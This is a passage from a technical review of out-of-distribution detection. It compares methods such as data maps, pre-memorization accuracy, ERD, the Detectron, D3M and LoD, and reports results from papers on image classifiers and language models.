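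In the last row, all the text comes from the same dataset and only the categories are new. The pretrained model is hardly better than chance, and fine-tuning improves detection a lot. With a different distance measure, based on the nearest training examples, the improvement was smaller, from 0.816 to 0.925.

A data map would miss the early signal in the first two rows because it starts after the first epoch and records the probability of a label, which means little until the model has learned to assign the task's labels. A trajectory of distances that began with the pretrained model would capture this signal.

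Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping training early as a compromise between detection and accuracy. That makes sense for text from a new domain, but if the unfamiliar texts are on new topics within a familiar domain, stopping early could reduce both.

### One architecture, 56 ways of training it

The number of epochs is only one part of a training recipe. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 finished ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet, using 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets. Averaged over the detectors and datasets, the models' AUROC ranged from 70.6% to 89.7%. Since the architecture and the ID data were the same, these differences came from training.

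Higher accuracy went with better detection only up to about 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was .38 among models up to about that level and −.08 among models at or above it. Most of the less accurate models had trained on images altered to fool them, so the positive correlation may partly reflect that training.

The most accurate model, at 80.9%, had an average AUROC of only 74.3%. Its training recipe includes MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. These techniques made the model's internal representations less varied, and the range of its highest raw outputs narrowed. ReAct, a detector that limits unusually large internal values, performed much worse with this recipe. Its FPR95 on iNaturalist was 88.6%, up from 16.8% with the original recipe.

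Other detectors were less sensitive to the recipe. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, lost an average of only 1.7 points compared with its result on the original model. The pairing of model and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the model (10%) or the detector (7%) alone. The kind of OOD data accounted for 34%.

These comparisons are between finished models, so they can't show whether detection peaked during any one run. However, two of the recipes came in different lengths. Training with PixMix for 180 epochs instead of 90 raised accuracy from 77.4% to 78.2% but lowered AUROC from 88.1% to 87.3%. With MoCo v3, which first learns from unlabeled images, going from 100 to 1,000 epochs raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.6% and AUROC from 84.1% to 85.6%. The AUROC differences are small and there is only one model of each length, but these results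 don't support a rule that longer training always helps or always harms detection.

The study also helps explain why detection might improve early in training, as the hypothesis predicts. The highest class probability separated correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but misclassified ID images from OOD images with only 67.7%. Early in training, a model misclassifies many ID images, and a detector based on confidence easily mistakes them for OOD. As the model learns to classify these images, the detector improves even if the model's confidence on OOD images stays the same. Once the model classifies most ID images correctly, detection can no longer improve much this way, and any growth in confidence on OOD images can make it worse. GRAM should improve less from this early learning, since its AUROC was 89.7% for both groups of ID images.

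### Accuracy before memorization

Late training can also hide differences between training examples. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (2024), Katie Kang, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B, on mathematics problems with worked solutions. In one problem, Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. The only right answer is 72, but there are many ways to write the solution. A model that gets 72 in its own words has probably learned something more general than one that can only reproduce the solution from the training set.

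To tell these cases apart, Kang and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how surprising the model finds the exact training solution. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gives every word of the solution a probability of 1. They count an example as memorized when its perplexity is at or below a threshold $p$. If $A_m$ is the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct after epoch $m$, and $P_m$ is the perplexity, then pre-memorization accuracy is

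$$\min\Bigl\{\max_{m'\le m} A_{m'}\,\mathbb{1}[P_{m'}>p],\; A_m\Bigr\}$$

This is roughly the model's best accuracy on the example before memorizing it. The minimum lowers the score if the model has since become less accurate.

Here are two invented examples with a threshold of 1.2:

| Example | Accuracy, epochs 1 to 4 | Perplexity, epochs 1 to 4 | Pre-memorization accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved before memorization | .3, .7, 1, 1 | 1.8, 1.4, 1.1, 1.05 | .7 |
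| Memorized without solving | 0, .1, 1, 1 | 1.8, 1.4, 1.1, 1.05 | .1 |

By the last epoch, the model gets both examples right every time, and only the earlier epochs distinguish them.

Averaged over the training set, pre-memorization accuracy closely matched test accuracy and explained 88% to 97% of its variation, depending on the model and dataset. Kang and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each combination, which helps the fit, but kept it the same across learning rates, training lengths and amounts of data.

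Pre-memorization accuracy was also informative about individual examples. Kang and colleagues made the model begin its solutions to training questions with "First" or "We know that", so that it could not just repeat the memorized text. Accuracy fell sharply on examples with low pre-memorization accuracy, while the model mostly still solved those with high pre-memorization accuracy.

This is evidence that the early part of a trajectory can contain information missing from the finished model's answers. But the altered questions came from the training set and the measure requires a known answer, so we cannot draw conclusions from this result about detecting unfamiliar inputs.

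### Why averaging over epochs can weaken the signal

For image classifiers scored by energy, detection seems to work best after the network has learned the common patterns but before it fits the last exceptions, somewhat like the early window for autoencoders. For text from a new domain, detection can work best before fine-tuning starts. Confidence on a data map weights every recorded epoch equally, so it combines these stages with others in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs hardly differ.

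Suppose the average OOD score exceeds the average ID score by 0, .10, .40, .20 and .10 at five successive epochs, and scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of .20. At the third epoch, the AUROC is .92. Averaging each input's scores over all five epochs reduces the gap to .16. If each input stays the same distance above or below its group's average at every epoch, the averaged scores still have a standard deviation of .20, and the AUROC falls to .71.

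Averaging also helps by smoothing out random changes from one epoch to the next. If each input's deviations from its group's average were independent between epochs, the spread would shrink to .09 and the AUROC of the average would be .90, almost as good as at the best epoch. Real trajectories probably fall somewhere between these cases. Averaging hurts detection more when the gap changes sign during training, as could happen with Variance of Gradients.

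Using only the best epoch would avoid the problem, but which epoch looks best depends on the OOD examples used to choose it. For the RoBERTa models, a user who tuned the stopping point on text from another domain would choose the pretrained model, which was worse at recognising new categories of news.

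## Retraining on unseen inputs with arbitrary labels

Another way to test whether an input is unfamiliar is to keep training the model on it with an arbitrary label. The model tends to learn these labels faster for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose every photograph in a new batch of dogs and bicycles is labelled "cat", and the original training set contains labelled dogs but no bicycles. The kernel model predicts that the new label will be slower to learn for the dogs, because of the labelled dogs in the training set. A detector can therefore flag the inputs for which the model learns a wrong label fastest.

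### ERD: one label for a whole batch

Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, describe a hospital that collects a week's worth of unlabelled X-rays, a few of which may show a new disease. The hospital already has a classifier trained on labelled X-rays of known diseases. Their method, ERD, works as follows:

1. Choose one of the classifier's existing labels and give it to every input in the unlabelled batch.
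2. Starting from the trained classifier, continue training on the labelled data and the batch together.
3. Keep the version of the model that is most accurate on a separate validation set of labelled ID data.
4. Go back to the original classifier and repeat with another label, until there are two to five models.
5. Score each input by how much the models' predictions for it differ.

The third step keeps the models from learning the wrong label for familiar inputs. A model that starts to learn "cat" for the dogs in the batch will also label some validation dogs as cats, so its validation accuracy falls. This drop shows that training has gone on too long, and detecting it requires no OOD examples.

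The method needs several labels because each one is correct for part of the batch. A model trained with the whole batch labelled "cat" learns that label as easily for new photographs of cats as for bicycles. A second model, trained with the same batch labelled "dog", should still recognise the cats but classify the bicycles as dogs.

If $p_i(c\mid x)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives label $c$, and there are $K$ models, the score is the average distance between pairs of models:

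$$s(x)=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\;\frac12\sum_{c}\bigl|p_i(c\mid x)-p_j(c\mid x)\bigr|$$

Here is an invented example with three models. The probabilities are for cat, dog and bird, in that order:

| Photograph | Model trained with "cat" | Model trained with "dog" | Model trained with "bird" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | .90, .05, .05 | .05, .90, .05 | .05, .05, .90 | .85 |
| Dog | .10, .85, .05 | .02, .96, .02 | .03, .87, .10 | .09 |

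A more common way to score an ensemble is to average the models' probabilities and take the entropy of the average. But entropy would also flag an image for which every model gives 0.50 to "cat" and 0.50 to "dog", even though the models agree. Over six pairs of datasets, five-model ERD had an average AUROC of 0.94 with the disagreement score and 0.77 with entropy.

Țifrea and colleagues' learning curves show the reversal directly. In one experiment, SVHN digits 0 to 4 were the known classes and 5 to 9 were new. The model learned the arbitrary label for the new digits first and for the familiar ones much later. Validation accuracy started to fall after seven epochs. The order was the same for the other datasets they plotted, and the model usually needed only one epoch to learn the label for the OOD images.

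The reversal is weaker for near-OOD inputs. When five CIFAR-10 classes were known and the other five were new, the model took longer to learn the arbitrary label for the new classes. According to Țifrea and colleagues, this is because the new classes resemble the known ones, so the labelled data also influence the predictions for the new images. Validation accuracy started to fall around epoch 8, before the model had learned the arbitrary label for all the new images.

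### When a good stopping point is certain to exist

Țifrea and colleagues prove that, for a simple kind of data, there is a moment when the model has learned the arbitrary label for all the OOD inputs in the batch but for none of the ID inputs it is wrong for. The proof applies Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak's theorem on label noise, with the wrongly labelled ID inputs as the noise. It assumes that:

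- the labelled data and the batch together form clusters of similar size, with every input close to the center of its cluster
- clusters with different labels are far enough apart
- OOD inputs have clusters of their own or share one whose main label is the arbitrary label
- wrong labels make up only a small fraction of any cluster
- the model is a wide two-layer network that trains only its first layer, using squared error

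The number of training steps is then proportional to $\lVert C\rVert^2/\lambda$, where $C$ is the matrix of cluster centers and $\lambda$ measures how well the network can tell the centers apart. If two centers are nearly the same, $\lambda$ is close to zero and training takes many more steps. This fits the slower learning on CIFAR-10.

With ten classes, the theorem allows at most 1/36 of the labels in a cluster, or about 2.8%, to be wrong. In the experiments with all of CIFAR-10 as ID data, each class had about 4,000 labelled images and another 500 in the batch. If each class were a single cluster, about 11% of the labels would be wrong in every class except the one whose label the batch was given. The theorem therefore doesn't cover these experiments, though ERD worked well in them.

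### How well ERD recognises new classes

The near-OOD tests split a dataset's classes in half, with equal numbers of familiar and new images in the batch. Țifrea and colleagues measured AUROC on separate images from the same classes:

| Known and new classes | Ordinary ensemble | Training set against batch | nnPU | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 5 and 5 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 and 5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
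| CIFAR-100, 50 and 50 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The ordinary ensemble is five networks that never train on the batch. "Training set against batch" is a two-way classifier that learns to tell labelled images from unlabelled ones, also with early stopping. The nnPU method has a similar aim, but Țifrea and colleagues gave it the true share of OOD images in the batch, which a user would not normally know. ERD used three small networks.

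Access to the batch does not by itself explain ERD's results. On CIFAR-100, both of the other methods that used the batch did worse than the ensemble that did not. Those two methods also do not use the class labels, which ERD uses to make the arbitrary label conflict with what the model has learned about each familiar class.

However, ERD's lead over the ordinary ensemble on CIFAR-100 is small. At a threshold that catches 95% of the new-class images, ERD would flag 59% of the familiar ones, compared with 65% for the ensemble. The lead is much larger on some far-OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, ERD scored 1.00 and the ensemble scored 0.84.

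Pretraining can help more than the batch does if the pretraining data includes the relevant classes. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, scored 0.97 on the CIFAR-10 split, while five-model ERD scored 0.93. But on the SVHN split, the transformer scored 0.89 and ERD scored 0.95. Țifrea and colleagues point out that ImageNet-21k includes the CIFAR classes, so the transformer had already learned features that distinguish them.

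On a benchmark of medical images, ERD had an average AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method. That average includes easy cases, such as images of a completely different kind. The hospital's actual problem is detecting unseen diseases in chest X-rays. On that task, five-model ERD scored 0.77 on one collection and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on another.

### Detectron: trying to disagree on a small batch

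*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) uses the same effect to decide whether a whole batch has shifted. Its method, the Detectron, trains a copy of the deployed classifier to stay correct on the training data while changing its answers on the new batch. The copy can change its answers more easily on unfamiliar inputs, because the training data largely determine its answers on familiar ones.

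The copy needs a target for inputs on which it should disagree. Simply maximising the usual loss would be unstable, because the loss has no upper limit. Ginsberg and colleagues instead minimise

$$\tilde\ell(x)=-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\neq f(x)}\log g_c(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the original prediction, $g_c(x)$ is the probability the copy gives label $c$, and $N$ is the number of labels. If the original classifier predicts "dog" and the other labels are "cat" and "bird", the loss is lowest when the copy gives .50 to each of those two.

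This loss has a weight of $1/(n+1)$ for a batch of $n$ inputs. For ten inputs the weight is 1/11, so disagreeing on all ten earns 10/11 of a point, less than the one point for getting one training example right. Training stops early if validation accuracy falls by more than 5%. The Detectron then sets aside the inputs on which the copy disagrees and trains another copy on the rest, up to five copies in total. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch on which at least one copy disagrees with the original.

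A flexible model can learn to disagree on some familiar inputs too, so the disagreement rate is hard to interpret on its own. Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the procedure on 100 random sets of held-out ID data, each the same size as the new batch. The Detectron flags the new batch if its disagreement rate is higher than the rates for 95% of these sets. Another version compares the entropy of the models' average predictions instead.

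They tested three shifts that made the original classifier worse. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set for CIFAR-10 with similar-looking images, and accuracy on it fell from 87% to 77%. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes, and accuracy fell from 93% to 81% at a new hospital. The third dataset contains heart patients' records from several countries. All three use familiar labels, so they test covariate shift rather than new classes.

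The figures are the percentage of shifted batches that each method detected with 10, 20 and 50 inputs, at a false alarm rate of 5%:

| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 45 / 88 / 100 |
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23 / 40 / 74 | 10 / 11 / 13 | 2 / 0 / 32 |
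| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 | 13 / 32 / 64 |
| Training a classifier to recognise the new batch | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 | 15 / 51 / 98 |

The ordinary ensemble is a baseline for testing batches without retraining. On Camelyon17, its disagreement detected the shift in 13% of batches of 50, while the Detectron detected it in 97% of batches of 10. On CIFAR-10.1, the Detectron's gain over the ensemble with ten images is within the margin of error, and the Detectron would miss about two thirds of such batches. The heart disease comparison is less fair because the Detectron used decision trees there and the ensembles used neural networks.

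As in unsupervised outlier detection, the effect is clearest during a limited window of training. In a test with 100 images per batch, disagreement rose faster on CIFAR-10.1 than on CIFAR-10, and the gap was widest after about 50 training steps. Ten steps were enough to tell shifted batches from unshifted ones almost perfectly. With much longer training, the disagreement rate approached 1 on both datasets, so the test could no longer tell them apart. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when the rate on ID data is about one half.

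### How the same input can be both hard and easy

These results don't contradict Adila and Kang's hypothesis, because the two set-ups measure difficulty against different targets. When a held-out input keeps its true label, difficulty means that the model makes an error. When an input gets an arbitrary label, difficulty means that the label conflicts with what the model has learned from other data. The table shows what the kernel account would predict for a classifier of cats, dogs and birds:

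| New photograph | Held out, with its true label | In training, with the label "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | Easy | Hard, because labelled dogs contradict it |
| Dog unlike any in the training set | Often hard | Easy, because little contradicts it |
| Dog that looks like a cat | Hard, because the model predicts "cat" | Hard, because labelled cats contradict it |
| Bicycle | No true label available | Easy, because little contradicts it |

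The two measures give opposite results for the unusual dog. The dog that looks like a cat is hard by both measures, so a method like ERD would probably miss it even though the classifier gets it wrong.

Ginsberg and colleagues found some evidence that the two kinds of difficulty are linked. As they added copies and set aside the inputs on which any copy disagreed, the original classifier's accuracy on the remaining inputs rose. The classifier had therefore been wrong more often on the inputs whose predictions were easily changed. Many of these inputs would be low on a data map drawn with their true labels, as Adila and Kang expected.

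In *LoD*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) turn the reversal into a detector that works much like an upside-down data map. They give the whole unlabelled batch one new label, such as "class 101" for a classifier with 100 classes, which is right for the OOD images and wrong for the familiar ones. They average each unlabelled image's loss over 100 epochs and use a standard clustering method to split the images into two groups. They treat the group with the lower average loss as OOD and use it to train the final detector.

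The familiar images had higher losses that also fluctuated more. On a data map drawn with the new label, the OOD images would be in the easy-to-learn region, and the familiar ones would have lower confidence and higher variability.

Geng and colleagues' hardest tests took the ID and OOD classes from the same dataset. With six known and four new CIFAR-10 classes, and OOD images making up 10% of the data mixed into the batch, LoD had an AUROC of 99.4%, compared with 97.4% for SAL, the best competitor. On Tiny ImageNet, LoD scored 91.6% and SAL 86.7%, but at the threshold where LoD accepted 95% of ID images, it also accepted 48% of OOD images.

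ERD and LoD both give the whole batch one label at a time, so similar OOD images reinforce each other. Random labels would make them conflict. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports a related test on SAL, which picks out likely OOD images using gradients that are normally calculated with the model's predicted labels. With random labels, the share of OOD images that SAL accepted as in-distribution rose from 1.9% to 57.4%, and the paper attributes this to misleading gradients. SAL does not measure the order of learning, so this is only indirect evidence about ERD, but it shows that an arbitrary label cannot always replace a predicted one.

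### What the batch has to contain

All these methods need a batch of new inputs, so they can't give an immediate answer about a single input. Țifrea and colleagues recommend ERD for offline use, like the hospital's weekly check. They don't recommend it for very rare outliers, because the batch should contain at least a few examples of each new class. Batch size can also matter. Reducing the batch from 5,000 images to 1,000 lowered five-model ERD's AUROC on the CIFAR-10 split from 0.93 to 0.87, though the AUROC hardly changed on CIFAR-100.

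The batch also must not overwhelm the labelled data. If it contained more dogs than the training set, most of the dogs would have the wrong label, and the model could learn that label early. LoD controls this by putting 96 labelled and 32 unlabelled images in each training step. Geng and colleagues found that results kept improving from 100 to 500 epochs, so the stopping point can matter less when the two sets are carefully balanced.

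If a batch has no OOD inputs, LoD would still label some inputs OOD, because its clustering step always produces two groups and treats one as OOD. ERD instead compares each score with a threshold, which the user can set using familiar data.

A detector tuned on one batch may also fail on other kinds of unfamiliar input. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) warns that unlabelled data can mislead a detector if they differ from the OOD inputs it later receives. ERD handled a mild case of this mismatch well. After training on clean images of five new CIFAR-10 classes, it had an average AUROC of 0.91 on heavily corrupted images of the same classes. This result provides little evidence of how it would handle classes missing from the batch.

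### The cost of retraining, and a way to avoid it

ERD's retraining took about five minutes on two graphics processors for these small images. Training each model from scratch raised the AUROC on the CIFAR-10 split from 0.93 to 0.96, but took 100 epochs per model instead of at most 10. The Detectron's 100 calibration runs can involve up to 500 short training runs, although the user can do them before deployment. Each new batch then requires up to five more training runs and access to the original training data, which privacy rules may forbid.

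Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid retraining after deployment with a method called D3M. Their classifier's last layer produces a range of possible outputs for each input. D3M draws many sets of predictions from this range and finds the set that disagrees most with the classifier's usual answers. It raises an alarm if that disagreement is unusually high compared with batches of ID data. D3M therefore measures how uncertain the predictions already are, not how quickly new labels can change them.

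With 50 inputs, D3M detected 74% of shifted batches on CIFAR-10.1, 99% on Camelyon17 and 69% on the heart disease data. The disagreement version of the Detectron detected 83%, 96% and 82%. This comparison seems to give D3M an advantage, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed a false alarm rate of 10%, while their figures for the Detectron match those Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also left out the Detectron's stronger entropy version.

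D3M's results varied a lot between training runs. On batches of 20 heart patients, its average detection rate was 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that larger batches may be needed to confirm that a shift is harmful.

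## Unfamiliar inputs that the model finds easy

The Detectron and D3M are designed to detect shifts that harm a model's accuracy, but new data do not always make the task harder. A classifier may be as accurate on a new source as on the old one, or it may give wrong answers confidently. A detector that relies on signs of difficulty, without access to the true labels, is likely to miss both cases.

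### Shifts that leave accuracy intact

MNLI's training set includes only five of its ten genres. The "matched" development set uses the same five genres, and the "mismatched" one uses the other five. The RoBERTa-large model that Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on the full training set got 90.2% of the matched pairs and 90.1% of the mismatched pairs right.

This nearly rules out Adila and Kang's hypothesis. As with WNLI, accuracy limits how many examples can stay in the hard-to-learn region, here to at most 9.9% of the mismatched pairs and 9.8% of the matched ones. The earlier formula, which estimates how well the accuracy gap alone would separate ID from OOD examples, gives an AUROC of 0.5005. Most of the mismatched pairs can't have stayed hard, though the model could still have learned them a little later than the matched ones.

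A model can also do better on the unfamiliar inputs, which gives the gap the wrong sign. A model trained on WinoGrande scored 79.7% on WinoGrande's own validation set and 86.0% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Swayamdipta and colleagues treated as OOD. The formula then gives an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair because WinoGrande's evaluation data had been filtered to make it harder. But the same problem could occur in a real deployment whenever the familiar inputs are harder than the unfamiliar ones.

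Accuracy does fall on other new data. The MNLI model scored only 65.0% on NLI Diagnostics, a set of sentence pairs that test particular kinds of linguistic and logical knowledge. The formula gives 0.63 for this set. The mismatched pairs and the diagnostic pairs both differ from the training data, so the size of the gap probably depends more on how hard the new examples are than on whether they are new.

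### Shortcuts that make unusual examples easy

Unusual training examples can be easier to learn than ordinary ones if they share a simple feature that goes with their label. Backdoor attacks are an extreme case, in which someone tampers with part of a training set so that the model links an irrelevant feature to a particular label.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured how quickly a network learned tampered examples under nine attacks. Each attack tampered with a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images. During the first few epochs, the average loss fell much faster on the tampered images than on the clean ones, and under six of the attacks the loss on tampered images was almost zero after two epochs. This loss also fell faster when tampered images made up a larger share of the data.

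The kernel account predicts this for a large group of similar examples with consistent labels. The tampered images share a strong feature, while clean images of trucks, for example, vary much more. On a data map, many of the tampered examples would be above the clean ones, so removing the hard-to-learn region to clean the dataset would leave them in.

These loss curves are averages, and some tampered examples kept a high loss. The difference is also temporary, because many clean examples had a low loss after about 20 epochs.

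Ordinary datasets also contain shortcuts, such as word overlap in MNLI. If a held-out input has the shortcut feature, the model may assign it the associated label early in training, however unfamiliar the rest of the input is. The input then looks easy if that label is correct, and a detector that uses predicted labels will still score it as easy if the label is wrong.

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He found that detection based on a classifier's probabilities failed completely on challenge sets where misleading features made the classifier overconfident. Measuring how predictable the text was with a language model worked slightly better, but this method could miss unfamiliar texts with repeated words, because repetition makes a text much more predictable.

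### Confident predictions far from the training data

A classifier can also be confident about inputs that share no obvious features with the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this is unavoidable for a common type of network.

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs divides the input space into finitely many regions and acts as a linear function within each. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region it never leaves. From then on, each label's raw output changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the top label and the others keeps growing. If the gap between two labels equals the multiplier, the top label's probability is .73 at a multiplier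 of 1, .88 at 2 and .993 at 5. The theorem covers almost every starting input, provided no two labels have identical weights in any region.

Real images have a limited range of pixel values, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise images until their CIFAR-10 network gave one label a probability of 99.9%, then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. The network still gave one label a probability above 95% for 99.9% of the clipped images.

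They also tested the same network on more ordinary inputs. The last two columns of the table describe a second network, half of whose training images were noise. Its training pushed it to spread its probability evenly over the labels for these images. "Top probability" is the average probability of the highest-ranked label, whether or not that label is right:

| Images | Top probability | AUROC | Top probability, trained with noise | AUROC, trained with noise |
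|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | .949 | – | .946 | – |
| SVHN house numbers | .800 | .850 | .327 | .978 |
| CIFAR-100 | .764 | .856 | .761 | .850 |
| Noise | .825 | .827 | .100 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise the top probability | 1.000 | .035 | .985 | .032 |

The ordinary network gave house numbers an average top probability of .80, while equal probabilities across the ten classes would give .10. The top probability still helped separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, with an AUROC of .85. When someone alters the noise to fool the network, the ranking almost completely reverses, so the noise nearly always gets a higher top probability than familiar inputs do.

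Training on noise solved the problem for noise and helped a lot with house numbers, but it didn't help with CIFAR-100. A stronger version, which trained on the worst-case alteration of each noise image, also solved it for the altered noise (AUROC .999) but not for CIFAR-100 (.852). The model seems to learn to be uncertain about inputs that look like noise, which doesn't help with photographs of unfamiliar objects.

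Katie Kang and colleagues found that predictions tend towards the training set's label frequencies as inputs become less familiar. Their finding need not conflict with these results, because they studied mostly natural shifts, while the theorem concerns inputs with ever more extreme values. The averages for house numbers and CIFAR-100 fit a partial move towards .10 but remain far from it.

Hein and colleagues measured the probabilities only after training, so their results do not show how much the probabilities changed from one epoch to the next. In the kernel model, the probabilities could have been quite stable for inputs that resemble a training class.

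### Uncertainty about the label

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such failures come from misunderstanding what a classifier measures. A classifier's probabilities express uncertainty about which of its labels to choose, and nothing in ordinary training requires that uncertainty to be higher for inputs from a different distribution.

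The simplest example is a small network trained to tell cars from trucks. It classified many dogs as trucks, and its probabilities for dogs had almost the same distribution as its probabilities for real trucks, so no threshold on those probabilities could separate the two groups. The network only had to learn features that distinguish trucks from cars, and dogs happened to fall on the truck side.

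The opposite error occurs with familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects with their own labels, so it is reasonable for a model's prediction to be uncertain. When Li, Lu and colleagues compared only these photographs with images of new classes, the AUROC dropped to about 0.6.

Larger models reduce the problem but do not remove it. Across 14 image models and three OOD datasets, a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images also accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average. The largest model, pretrained on internet-scale data, still accepted 45% to 56% of them, depending on the dataset.

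They found the same problem in a language model, BART, trained on MNLI. With its threshold set to accept 95% of MNLI pairs, the detector accepted 95.6% of pairs from SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, while random guessing would have accepted 95%. The detector did somewhat better on QNLI, accepting 82.6%.

Li, Lu and colleagues did not test trajectories, but their objection applies to any trajectory of label probabilities. If the model has not learned a feature that separates dogs from trucks by any checkpoint, recording more checkpoints won't reveal one. Trajectories can help only if the model has information at some stage of training that is missing at the end, as with the pretrained language models that recognised text from another domain better before fine-tuning than after it.

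A model's internal representations often contain the information needed to detect OOD inputs, but it is hard to find. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on representations of both ImageNet and OOD images, although ordinary detectors have no OOD images to train on. With the largest model, this classifier reached an AUROC of about 94% even on a difficult set of new classes. They also improved Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average by keeping only the most useful directions in the representation. But the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a user can't choose them without knowing which OOD inputs to expect.

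#### Would a better kind of uncertainty help?

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* takes the more common view that OOD detection requires accurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right given limited data. One way to estimate it is to measure disagreement within an ensemble. An ambiguous input, such as a photograph of two objects, can cause no epistemic uncertainty if every plausible model makes the same uncertain prediction.

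Li, Lu and colleagues object that more training data reduces epistemic uncertainty without making OOD inputs any more like ID ones. With unlimited ID data, the model would be certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty would disappear, but OOD inputs would still exist. In their experiment with three classes, OOD detection got worse as they added ID data.

The argument is strongest if the training data constrain every parameter. If familiar inputs never vary in some direction, adding more of them does not reduce the uncertainty in the parameter for that direction, so an input that differs in that direction would still stand out. The dogs in the truck example would be a problem in either case, because the network's features already place them among the trucks.

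#### Why modelling the inputs is not a complete answer

Another option is to ignore the labels and estimate how probable the input is. Li, Lu and colleagues show that even a perfect model of familiar inputs need not be the best detector. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs come from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar data treats numbers far from 0 in either direction as improbable, and it has an AUROC of .86. Ranking the numbers from low to high gives .92, because OOD inputs are rarely far below 0.

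The best score is the ratio of an input's probability under the OOD distribution to its probability under the familiar one. Estimating only the second probability leaves the numerator unknown. The result can be much worse with images than in this example. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites work by Nalisnick and colleagues in which image-generating models assigned some OOD datasets a higher probability than their own training data.

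### Is predicting failure the better aim?

If a model handles an unfamiliar kind of input well, failing to flag it may not matter. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safety monitor should try to catch a model's errors, whether or not the inputs are familiar. OOD detection is a substitute for catching errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers camera-based aircraft landing, gives the usual justification that networks tend to perform worse outside their training distribution.

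Guérin and colleagues show how poor the substitute can be by brightening CIFAR-10 test images. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three increasing levels of brightness. Suppose a monitor perfectly separates 5,000 original images from 5,000 at the mildest level. It rejects all the brightened images, including 4,020 that the network would have classified correctly, and accepts 315 originals that the network gets wrong. It also isn't obvious that the mildly brightened images should count as OOD.

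New classes are a simpler case, because every alarm is useful, although a perfect OOD detector would still miss errors on familiar classes.

Guérin and colleagues suggest that a set of inputs could count as OOD for a particular model if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. The mismatched MNLI pairs would then probably not be OOD. Defining OOD this way would remove such counterexamples to Adila and Kang's hypothesis, but it would also make the hypothesis nearly true by definition, since the model would have to fail often on any set that counted as OOD.

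A data map with true labels measures failure quite directly, but anyone who has those labels can compare them with the model's predictions instead. It would be more useful to know whether a score without labels can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

#### A test on harmless shifts

Arora, Huang and He's experiments provide such a test. They fine-tuned RoBERTa as a classifier on one dataset and used its top probability to detect text from another. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model, on the same text and used its perplexity as the OOD score. These are some of their 12 pairs of datasets. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, Yelp contains reviews of businesses, and the others test inference:

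| Training data | New data | Change in accuracy, points | AUROC, top probability | AUROC, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | SNLI | +6.9 | .451 | .812 |
| RTE | MNLI | +2.2 | .555 | .814 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | +0.6 | .575 | .987 |
| IMDB | Yelp | −0.1 | .671 | .779 |
| MNLI | RTE | −8.3 | .765 | .680 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | −9.3 | .859 | .989 |
| SNLI | RTE | −22.6 | .787 | .946 |

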